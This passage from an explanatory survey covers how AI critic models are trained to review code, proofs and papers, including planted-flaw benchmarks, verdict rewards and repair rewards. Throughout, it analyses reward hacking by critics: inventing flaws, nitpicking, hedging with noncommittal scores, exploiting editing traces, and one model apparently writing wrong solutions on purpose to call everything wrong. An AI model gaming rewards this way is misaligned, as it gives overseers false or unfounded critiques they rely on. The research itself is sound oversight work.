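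The comparison with the production version of ChatGPT, which had received much more training, was less clear. CriticGPT made fewer false claims, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to the difference in training and partly to reinforcement learning making the critic more cautious.

### Searching for a longer critique

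To get more comprehensive critiques out of this cautious critic, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure called *Force Sampling Beam Search*. Each CriticGPT comment starts by quoting, or highlighting, a passage of the code. The search makes the model highlight further passages and uses the reward model to choose among the results:

1. Force the model to start a critique by highlighting a passage, and sample *n* = 4 different completions.
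2. Keep the *k* = 2 completions with the highest reward-model scores.
3. Remove the end of each one, including any closing paragraph that highlights nothing. Force the model to highlight another passage, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been *d* = 4 rounds of sampling.
5. From all the critiques produced in any round, choose the one with the highest value of

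score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, producing 8. The total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28, or in general *n*[*k*(*d* − 1) + 1].

The length modifier sets how much an extra comment is worth. Suppose the search has come down to two critiques, with made-up scores:

| | Reward-model score | Highlighted passages | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.3 |
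|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 1.8 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Long critique | 1.2 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

With a modifier of 0.1, the search picks the short critique, and with 0.3 it picks the long one. The two tie at 0.2, where the bonus for the long critique's three extra comments offsets its 0.6-point lower score from the reward model. A developer can therefore adjust the length of critiques by changing the modifier, without retraining the critic.

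McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave critiques with two, three, four or five highlighted passages on average. They used the four-passage setting for their main results. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain false alarms and nitpicks. The researchers did not know which trade-off would be best for training other models.

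The search's results also depend on the critic it starts with. When McAleese and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT with the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

### What CriticGPT achieved in 2024

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, and they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. Part of that difference arises because McAleese and colleagues chose natural bugs that a person had already caught, so they were the kind of bug that people can find.

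Raters could prefer a CriticGPT critique even if some of its claims were false. CriticGPT produced false alarms and nitpicks less often than ChatGPT but much more often than humans did, and McAleese and colleagues called its rate "still quite high".

In one sample, CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. The program checked only whether a file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly warned that a directory with a similar name would pass the check, which is a serious security flaw. It also manufactured an objection, saying that opening files only for reading could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although the task had not asked for a way to write to files. A rater who gives the whole critique a good score because of the first comment also rewards the second.

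These results are from June 2024, with critics from the GPT-4 family. Mahmud's hardware test showed that some 2026 models reject very little correct work on short tasks even without this training, so the gain from training on planted bugs could be quite different today.

### Newer collections of planted flaws

Paying people to plant each flaw is expensive, and most newer collections use language models instead. These collections are meant for testing critics, but the same methods could produce training data. Four of the collections show how much the results depend on the method used to make the flaws.

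#### Errors that undermine a paper's claims

Xi and colleagues built the FLAWS benchmark from 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the main claims of every paper. For each claim, they rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined it. A fresh copy of the same model then discarded errors that looked too easy. It also searched each altered paper for the error, and Xi and colleagues removed any error it found. After all the filters, 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's remained. The final benchmark has 713 errors, one per altered paper.

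GPT-5 was the best of five models from 2025. Its list of up to ten suspect passages included the planted error in 39.1% of cases, and its first guess was right in 9.0%. These scores are low partly because the benchmark was designed to include only errors that the model planting them had failed to find.

The errors look fairly natural. Human annotators checked 118 of them, judged 110 to be valid scientific errors, and found no surface inconsistencies in the text. Most of the invalid ones restated an assumption or limitation the paper already had.

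#### Contradictions graded by severity

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) describes the Contradiction Benchmark, which contains 1,164 planted contradictions in 257 papers. A language model first mapped how each paper's evidence, methods and lesser claims support its main claims. The benchmark measures severity by the number of steps between a point and the nearest main claim, with main claims at zero and experimental details usually further away. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the paragraph containing a chosen point so that the paragraph contradicted that point.

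Teo and colleagues' own review system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims. The system wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as caught if any of the four reviews identified it. This system and the others they tested caught fewer flaws as the flaws got further from a main claim.

Some of the contradictions are easy to recognise as artificial. One paper described its method as the first of its kind, and the altered version describes it as "offering no novel or distinct approach", which hardly any real author would write. Human raters examined 50 contradictions and found that 34% did not flow from sentence to sentence, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. The 34% figure does not measure artificiality alone, because a contradiction may disrupt a paragraph even when a person writes it.

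The same system did much worse on real errors. Teo and colleagues gave it 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn and compared its reviews with the stated reasons for withdrawal. It named exactly the stated problem in 16% of cases and a similar one in 26%. The two tests are not directly comparable, because many of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics or physics and some of the withdrawal notes were vague.

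#### Weaknesses other than technical errors

The AAAI-26 conference gave every main-track paper an AI review. Its organisers tested the review system on 783 altered copies of papers from the previous year (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). A language model edited the papers to weaken their story, presentation, evaluation, correctness or significance. The organisers accepted an edit if the passage it replaced matched the original file and the paper still compiled. These checks keep the paper readable but do not ensure that the flaw looks natural.

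The AAAI-26 system examines each of the five aspects in a separate stage before writing a review. It caught 63.9% of the planted flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness, at 76.4%, and worst on significance, at 44.8%. The significance stage had caught 53.2% of the significance flaws, so the final reviews left out some that the system had already found.

This test counts only the planted flaws a review catches, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The conference's survey suggests that false alarms matter. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

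#### Sound and flawed solutions together

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected both sound and flawed solutions, which experts checked. The five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a group of specialist subjects that includes the constructed language Lojban. A model must first classify a solution as sound or flawed, then identify any error. The table gives the best result on each task for three of the datasets. F1 combines precision and recall in recognising sound solutions, and 1 is a perfect score.

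| Questions | Source of the flawed solutions | Verdict (F1) | Flaws correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | Models' own mistakes | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | Experts, who wrote them on purpose | 0.80 | 69% |
| Theorems | Models | 0.87 | 87% |

Models were worst at naming the experts' flaws, but the questions also differ in difficulty, so the source of the flaws may not be the reason. Some of the apparent misses are disagreements about where an error starts. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the sound and the flawed solution to each science question, its account of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time.

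Models that judged solutions about equally well could differ a good deal in how well they identified the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying what was wrong.

### Planted flaws that do not resemble natural ones

Whether planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones may depend on how they are planted. They were easier in Mahmud's hardware test, which planted faults automatically. CriticGPT's contractors tried to plant bugs that a critic would miss, and their bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find.

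A critic can also learn which kinds of flaw people tend to plant. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Training penalised false alarms and seldom rewarded reports of those errors, so CriticGPT received more reward when it left them out. A developer would not notice this by testing it on more planted bugs of the same kind.

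The newer collections probably cover missing information poorly. Rewriting a passage easily produces a false statement, but when a paper lacks a control experiment or code fails to handle an input, there is often no passage to rewrite. Song and Litvak both found that models are already worse at noticing omissions, and a critic trained mostly on rewritten passages would get little practice at finding them.

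McAleese and colleagues suggest training a model to plant flaws that resemble its own natural mistakes. A developer can also collect real mistakes that a test exposes, as Mahmud did with failed circuit designs. But such tests seldom exist for the long, open-ended work that people most need help with.

### Critics that detect the editing

Planting a flaw can leave traces unrelated to the flaw itself. The edited sentence may use different vocabulary, or a variable name may not match the rest of the program. A critic can earn reward by finding the passage that looks out of place and then inventing a reason why it is wrong. On work without planted flaws, it would object to passages just because their style differs from the rest.

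McAleese and colleagues tested for this problem by training separate models to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no obvious traces. Larger models did better, but they could have either understood the bugs or picked up fainter traces.

More reassuringly, they also found that critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong. The critics therefore seem to have relied at least partly on something other than the cues the detector used. This result is also the reverse of what Saunders and colleagues found with summaries, where the model could detect more flaws than it could explain.

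A more direct test would be to have the same people or models make harmless edits, such as rewording a correct sentence, and see whether the critic objects to them. The training set could also include such edits. If it contains as many harmless edits as harmful ones, traces of editing no longer predict a flaw.

Internet access creates another shortcut. Teo and colleagues point out that a system could find the original paper online and compare it with the altered copy. Training would strongly reward this, because the comparison would reveal every planted flaw without the critic having to understand the paper.

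### Real flaws that nobody planted

An automatic score based only on planted flaws, as in Song's test, counts any other real flaw the critic reports as a false alarm. A penalty for false alarms during training would then discourage the critic from reporting those flaws. Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers partly to limit this problem.

Peer reviewers miss many errors, so a published paper may still contain real flaws. Gehrunger and colleagues found a counterexample in most of the mathematics papers they searched. If papers like these served as the "clean" originals, a critic could lose reward for many true criticisms.

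This was less of a problem in CriticGPT's training because people rated each critique as a whole. A contractor could give credit for a real bug they had not planted, if they recognised it as real. The planted bug still had an advantage, because the contractor already knew it was real.

A developer can avoid the worst of the problem by using planted flaws only to measure what a critic misses. A critic that doesn't report the planted flaw has certainly missed something. When the critic reports something else, the planted flaw doesn't show whether that criticism is true, so someone has to check it separately.

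### Why training needs sound work

If nearly every work in the training set has a planted flaw, a critic can learn that there is always something to find. Suppose that some passage looks suspicious in 60% of flawed works and in 20% of sound ones. The chance that a work is flawed then depends heavily on how common flaws are:

| | 95% of works flawed | 50% of works flawed | 10% of works flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
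| Something looks suspicious | 98% | 75% | 25% |
| Nothing looks suspicious | 90% | 33% | 5% |

In a training set where 95% of works are flawed, the critic would be right to assume a flaw even when it sees nothing suspicious. If it keeps this habit in ordinary use, where perhaps 10% of works are flawed, it will object to sound work most of the time. Better detection does not fully solve this, because training rewards the critic for guessing that there is a flaw whenever it is unsure.

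Both OpenAI critics learned mainly from flawed work. In Saunders and colleagues' training data, every example critique followed a label marking the answer as flawed. For their artificial tasks, they trained the model to judge 100,000 answers, half of them wrong, but all 50,000 example critiques were of wrong answers. The model therefore learned to write critiques without seeing sound answers, although it did see them when learning to estimate whether an answer had a flaw.

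CriticGPT was trained mostly on tampered code, with some unmodified code. It is unclear how many of its false alarms came from this imbalance. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unmodified code do not settle the question, because the ratings for that code were also less consistent and some of it may have contained bugs. CriticGPT's search procedure adds to the false alarms because every candidate critique highlights at least one passage, so the search cannot select an empty critique even for perfect code.

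The original versions of altered works can be added to the training data as sound examples, but an original program may have a bug that nobody has noticed. Labeling that program as sound would teach the critic to ignore the bug. Programs that pass thorough tests are safer, as are solutions that experts have checked, like those in FindTheFlaws. The critic must also be able to report no flaws, and the reward for doing so on a sound work must be higher than the reward for a plausible nitpick.

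The share of flawed works in training need not match ordinary use exactly. If only 10% of the training set were flawed, the critic would mainly learn when to stay silent and would get little practice at finding flaws. An even split would give it more practice but, as the table shows, would also make it overestimate the chance of a flaw when flaws are rare. The developer would have to correct for that after training by raising the threshold for reporting a flaw.

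## Rewards for correct verdicts and for successful repairs

When a program can check the work, as with code that has tests or mathematics problems with known answers, a developer can train a critic without asking people to rate its critiques. The critic receives a *verdict reward* when its overall judgement of the work is correct, and a *repair reward* when another model reads the critique, revises the work and gets it right.

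Neither reward depends directly on whether the individual criticisms are true. Critic C from the `gcd` example earns the verdict reward without mentioning the bug. It can even earn the repair reward if the model revising the program spots the swapped arguments by itself.

### When objecting pays

Suppose a correct "flawed" verdict pays *a*, a correct "sound" verdict pays *b*, and errors pay nothing. A critic that thinks the work is flawed with probability *p* can expect *pa* from objecting and (1 − *p*)*b* from approving. Objecting pays better when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to

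*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* = *b*, the threshold is one half, so the critic should object whenever a flaw is more likely than not. If *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43. If the critic then estimates a 45% chance of a flaw, the expected reward is 0.36 for objecting and 0.33 for approving, so its best choice is to reject work that is probably sound by its own estimate. The model doesn't need to calculate this, because training reinforces whichever behavior gets more reward.

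The probability *p* also depends on how common flaws are in the training set. Let π be the share of flawed works, and let *L* be how many times likelier the critic's evidence would be if the work were flawed than if it were sound. By Bayes' rule, the critic should object when

*L* > (*b* / *a*) × (1 − π) / π.

Suppose a critic receives equal rewards for correctly objecting to flawed work and correctly approving sound work. If half the works are flawed, it should object when the evidence is likelier for flawed work than for sound work. If 90% are flawed, it should approve only when the evidence is more than nine times likelier for sound work. A weak critic may never see evidence that strong, in which case its best policy is to object every time. The developer can restore the original threshold by using equal numbers of flawed and sound works, or by making the reward for correct approvals nine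 times as large as the reward for correct objections.

Verdict rewards also work when an experiment determines whether the verdict is correct. *Verify Less, Evolve More*, from October 2026, describes a critic that judges ideas for machine-learning systems. The critic gives one of three verdicts and earns +1 if running the idea confirms the verdict and −1 if not, so it does best by naming the result it thinks most likely.

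### Unequal rewards and unequal data

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both influences on the threshold in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*. Their models wrote several solutions to a mathematics problem and then, in a step called *second-order rollout*, several critiques of a solution. Each critique ended in a verdict, and a correct verdict earned 0.7 whether it judged the solution right or wrong.

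Yang and colleagues then tried a reward of 0.8 for recognising a wrong solution and 0.6 for recognising a correct one. Precision rose and recall fell. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect. They do not say whether they calculated precision and recall for correct or flawed solutions, but the pattern fits only if it was for correct ones. A critic that objects more readily passes fewer solutions, so it recognises fewer of the correct ones (lower recall), but those it passes are more often correct (higher precision). For flawed solutions, the same change should raise recall and lower precision.

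Imbalance in the data had a similar effect on training. Only about 10% of the solutions by one 7-billion-parameter model were correct early on, rising to about 45% late in training. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing and rewarding the critiques, testing each critic on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions:

| Training data and reward | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Random solutions, equal rewards | 74.9% |
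| Random solutions, larger reward for the rarer kind | 77.4% |
| One correct and one wrong solution per problem | 78.6% |

The second method rewards the critic with 0.35 / *E* for recognising a correct solution and 0.35 / (1 − *E*) for recognising a wrong one, where *E* is the share of correct solutions. When *E* is 0.1, the rewards are 3.5 and 0.39, a nine-to-one ratio. Balancing the data instead worked slightly better, perhaps because a large reward for a rare example does not give the critic more such examples to learn from.

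A critic that also writes the solutions it judges can create the imbalance itself. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the critiques but let the model keep writing new solutions, it seemed to learn to write wrong solutions on purpose and then call everything wrong. Using a fixed set of solutions prevented this, as did also rewarding the model for correct solutions.

### Leniency after imitation

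A critic that has only imitated examples can have the opposite bias. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to criticise each step of its own mathematical solutions. The model first imitated critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers and, in the full version, for a correct verdict on its own final answer.

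| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Answers it judged wrong | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% | 4% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning without a verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% | 11% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% | 21% | 29% |

After imitation training, the model approved nearly everything. Reinforcement learning without a verdict reward made it somewhat stricter. Adding the verdict reward raised the share of wrong answers it rejected from 21.2% to 42.6%, but also raised the share of correct answers it rejected from about 4% to 10%.

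Most of this looks like a much lower threshold for objecting. The averages in the table give a *d′* of about 1.1 both after imitation and after training with the verdict reward, so the model hardly improved at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For individual steps, labeled by GPT-5-mini, *d′* rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

These comparisons are rough because each version of the model judged its own answers, and Xu and colleagues ran the training only once. The version trained by imitation also gave a readable final verdict in only 54% of cases, compared with 78% for the full version.

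### Paying a code critic for repairs

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the repair reward to train a code critic with a method they call CTRL. The critic reviews a program, and a second model, which does not change during training, revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters.

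An untrained critic rarely causes a successful repair, so it would have little reward to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They ran each program and gave the model a hint about the result:

- If the program passed, the hint encouraged brief positive feedback.
- If it failed completely, the hint suggested starting again.
- If it failed some tests, the hint gave the error message and the details of the failed test.

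The model wrote critiques using these hints, and the critic learned to imitate the critiques without seeing the hints.

Reinforcement learning came second. The critic wrote a group of critiques of the same program, and the algorithm compared each critique's reward *R* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ.

Training makes a critique more likely if its *A* is positive and less likely if its *A* is negative. Suppose only the first of four critiques leads to a working program. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so *A* is about +1.73 for the first critique and −0.58 for each of the others.

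If every critique in the group leads to a working program, they all get zero. So when a correct program still works after four false alarms, training does nothing to discourage the critic from raising them.

Many correct programs do not survive, though, and there the repair reward discourages false alarms. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, Xie and colleagues found:

| Critic | Programs correct after one revision | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
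|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The figures above are shares of the whole set, in which only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with. Revisions based on the imitation-trained critic's reviews broke 38% of those correct programs, compared with 11% after reinforcement learning.

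The critic's verdicts improved much less in this second stage. Their average F1 score for passing and failing programs rose from 61.2% to 68.6% through imitation, then to 69.1% with the repair reward. The reward seems to have mainly changed the critic's instructions to the second model.

The benefit partly carried over to a stronger model. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, one round of CTRL's criticism raised its success rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own criticism raised it only to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%).

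CTRL also led to larger rewrites. When Qwen2.5-Coder revised its own LiveCodeBench programs using CTRL's feedback, 16.6% of them ran out of time, up from 10.5% before revision. Xie and colleagues think the trained critic is more likely to recommend structural changes. That may be good advice, but a rewritten program can pass its tests even if the critic never found the original flaw.

### Why repair rewards can make a critic timid or aggressive

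Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three repair rewards on school mathematics problems. They had first trained the model that revises the answers to follow critiques faithfully. The rewards depend on whether the answer was right before and after the revision:

| Reward | Wrong, then right | Right, still right | Right, then wrong | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
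| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction bonus | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic overly cautious. Revisions turned fewer right answers wrong, but the share of wrong answers repaired hardly improved. The correction bonus made the critic aggressive, so revisions fixed more wrong answers but still turned right ones wrong. Each reward improved the critic's judgement of one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened its judgement of the other.

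Xi, Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards are based on the revised answers and neglect the critic's own verdict. A small calculation shows how the payments could push in these directions. Suppose that an objection to a wrong answer leads to a right one with probability *r*, that a right answer survives an objection with probability *k*, and that an approved answer stays as it is. Under either of the first two rewards, objecting pays better when

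*pr* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*).

The left side is the expected gain from repairing a wrong answer, and the right side is the expected loss from spoiling a right one. The two rewards give the same condition because the difference between them depends only on whether the original answer was right, which the critic cannot change. With the correction bonus, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so the right side is multiplied by 0.2.

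If *r* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.6, the critic should object under the first two rewards only when it is at least 67% sure of an error. Under the correction bonus, 29% is enough. Both thresholds would fall if the reviser repaired more errors and kept more right answers. The same reward can therefore train a critic to object more or less readily, depending on the reviser.

#### Training the verdict first

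Xi, Huang and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic receives only a verdict reward, which is 1 when it correctly judges the original answer. The second stage rewards the correctness of the revised answer and keeps the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2. It also penalises the critic for drifting too far from its behaviour at the end of the first stage.

They tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 3 billion parameters that answered 36.9% correctly without a critic:

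| Training of the critic | Answers correct after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Both stages, without the verdict reward and drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |

About 63% of the original answers were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 63% of the time. The critics trained by imitation and by CTRL did only slightly better. Two-stage training did much better, and its advantage was larger in verdicts than in final answers.

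Once the verdict had its own reward, the choice of repair reward mattered much less. Using the correction bonus in the second stage gave 47.7% correct answers and 82.0% correct verdicts, close to the results with the original reward.

The critic's advice seems to have improved too. In another test, a perfect checker identified the wrong answers, so the critics only had to help repair them. The critic trained in two stages still led to the most correct answers.

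### RefCritic's double reward

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) began *RefCritic* by showing that training a critic to imitate a larger model's critiques can make its verdicts much more accurate while barely helping a solver correct its answers. They trained the critic on about 10,000 such critiques, all with correct verdicts. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. The solver, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 14.4% of the problems correctly by itself, 14.5% with the untrained critic's help and 15.0% with the trained critic's help.

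The rise in verdict accuracy may overstate how much the critic improved. If the test used the solver's answers in their natural proportions, about 86% of them were wrong, and a critic that rejected every answer would have been more accurate than the trained one. Tang, Xiang and colleagues also found that the critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning. The critics' advice tended to be vague or to restate the problem.

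RefCritic adds a repair reward to the verdict reward:

*R* = *R*ⱼ + λ*R*ᵣ.

The verdict reward *R*ⱼ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The repair reward *R*ᵣ is the share of revised solutions that are correct, but the critic receives it only when it correctly judges the original solution wrong. The solver writes eight revisions for each critique, so a single lucky repair counts for less.

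This condition avoids one of the problems with rewarding only final correctness, because an unfounded objection earns nothing even if the final answer is still right. Yang and colleagues tried a repair bonus without the condition. A false objection that the solver ignored could then earn 0.7, nearly as much as the 0.8 for correctly approving the solution. The bonus still improved the critic's performance, so other effects evidently outweighed this incentive in their experiment.

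RefCritic's reward still slightly favours objecting. A correct "flawed" verdict receives an average reward of 1 + λ*r*, where *r* is again the chance of a successful repair, and a correct "sound" verdict receives 1. By the earlier formula, the critic should object when *p* > 1 / (2 + λ*r*). With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.45 if a fifth of repairs succeed and 0.33 if they all do.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues balanced the training data, keeping at most one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. To save computing time, they set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps, which left only the verdict reward, and to 1 for the next 300. The Qwen solver's accuracy after one round of criticism was:

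| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| 600 steps of verdict reward | 18.5% | 51.4% |
| A further 300 steps of verdict reward | 19.6% | 53.6% |
| A further 300 steps of both rewards instead | 21.2% | 55.7% |

The fairest measure of the repair reward's effect is the difference between the last two rows, about two percentage points. Most of the improvement over imitation came from the verdict reward.

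The repair reward added even less for a stronger solver, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy rose from 55.1% after the verdict stage to 56.3% on AIME 2025, fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024, and barely changed on the Olympiad problems.

Training on verdicts and repairs also seems to have made the criticisms more accurate. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a solution, the Qwen critic's average score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 and the DeepSeek-based critic's from 68.8 to 77.1. Neither critic had received labels for individual steps. The Qwen critic's output became about seven times as long during reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may come from working through each solution at greater length.

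### Correct verdicts with false criticisms

A reward for correct verdicts can improve a critic's reasoning on average and still go to many bad critiques. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students check critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The critic, a 2024 model called Qwen2.5-72B, gave the correct verdict 81.3% of the time, but 26.0% of all its critiques had a correct verdict and a poor analysis. Almost a third of the critiques that would have earned the reward were therefore poor.

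The students counted an analysis as poor if the critic rejected a wrong solution without finding the real error, or approved a correct solution while claiming one of its steps was wrong. Newer models can do much better on some tasks, such as the hardware reviews in Mahmud's test.

The label that determines the reward can also be misleading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, from September 2026, examines 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a reasoning error. Eight of the errors were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. In the other two solutions, the argument for the answer failed.

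If the developer labels all 24 solutions "sound", a critic loses its verdict reward whenever it rejects one. That is reasonable for most of these errors, provided the critic can still mention them without calling the solution flawed. But for the two failed arguments, the reward trains the critic to approve a solution that proves nothing.

### Repairs that the critique did not cause

Tang, Li and colleagues instead judge a critique by whether it leads to a correct solution. In their benchmark, the critic also writes the correction, so it could ignore the original solution and solve the problem from scratch. They wrote the prompt to discourage this, and 98 of the 100 critiques they checked by hand followed the instructions.

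Even so, the score depends heavily on how well the model can solve the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, working by itself, solved 96.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When it had to critique and correct other models' solutions, half of which were already right, it ended with 88.6% correct, so it would have scored higher by ignoring the solutions and solving the problems itself.

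Even when a separate model makes the repair, a critique can earn reward without identifying the error. Suppose a solver corrects 40% of its wrong answers when a critique merely tells it to look again, and 50% when the critique identifies the error. With one repair attempt per critique, the good critique earns more than the useless one 30% of the time, less 20% of the time, and the same otherwise. With eight attempts each, as in RefCritic, it earns more about 56% of the time and less about 26% of the time. Over many examples training should favour the good critique, but the useless one still collects a large reward, even if it contains a false alarm, as long as that prompts the solver to recheck its work.

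A critic could also earn the repair reward by simply giving the solver the right answer. Tang, Xiang and colleagues filtered RefCritic's imitation data to remove critiques that might give away the solution, but the repair reward does not penalise a critic for revealing it.

Whether a repair succeeds also depends on how the solver handles criticism. *ReCrit* describes a method that trains the solver to respond better to feedback. The method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after feedback from 38.2% to 51.5%, while a standard reinforcement-learning method reached 40.5%. If a developer trains the critic and solver together, an increase in successful repairs may therefore come from a better solver rather than better critiques.

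Some newer methods assess the critique as well as the repair. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, from June 2026, keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, from August 2026, compares a reward based only on whether the work improved with one from a judge that also reads the critique. The judge checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver acted on it and whether that part of the work got better. A critique followed by a lucky repair should then get a lower reward, provided the judge can distinguish real weaknesses from invented ones.

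## Rewards that check whether each reported flaw exists

When a critic's reward depends only on its verdict, it can reject flawed work for invented reasons without losing any reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described this loophole in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) while training models to write and assess mathematical proofs. They tried to close it by training a second model to check the criticisms.

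### A correct score with invented flaws

DeepSeek's critic reads a proof, describes any flaws and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They then trained the critic with the reward

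*R* = *format* × *score*, where *score* = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Here *s* is the mathematician's score and *s*′ is the critic's. The *format* term is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Like other verdict rewards, this one doesn't depend on which flaws the critic describes. A critic that invents a flaw usually loses reward if the proof is sound, because its low score for the proof is wrong, but not if the proof is flawed.

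The formula also favours a noncommittal score. A critic that cannot tell whether a proof works can give it 0.5 and cite some small gap as the reason, and the score will never be more than half a point off.

### A second model that checks the criticisms

The remedy began with more expert work. Mathematicians graded critiques that the first critic had written, according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict these grades. They then trained the critic again with

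*R* = *format* × *score* × *meta*,

where *meta* is the meta-verifier's grade. The grade is 0 if every reported flaw is false and 0.5 if only some are. If none is false, the grade is 1, but it drops to 0.5 when the critique misstates something or gives a score that does not follow from its flaws.

Take a made-up proof that if *n*² is divisible by 8, then *n* is divisible by 4. It reads: "Since 8 divides *n*², 8 divides *n*. Every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4, so 4 divides *n*." The statement is true, but the first step is false, because 8 divides 4² = 16 and does not divide 4. Everything else depends on that step, so suppose a mathematician gives the proof 0. Four critiques in the right format would earn:

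| Critique | Its score for the proof | *score* | *meta* | Reward without the check | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first step is false, as *n* = 4 shows | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second step is false, since a multiple of 8 need not be a multiple of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both steps are false | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two critiques give the same correct score, and only the first cites a real flaw. Without the check, training reinforces them equally.

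The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors, so it gives the last critique full marks. That critique gets no reward only because it gives the proof the wrong score.

After this training, the average grade of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted the mathematicians' scores as accurately as before. But the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The average also includes critiques that report no flaws, which nearly always get full marks. New grades from mathematicians would be much stronger evidence of improvement.

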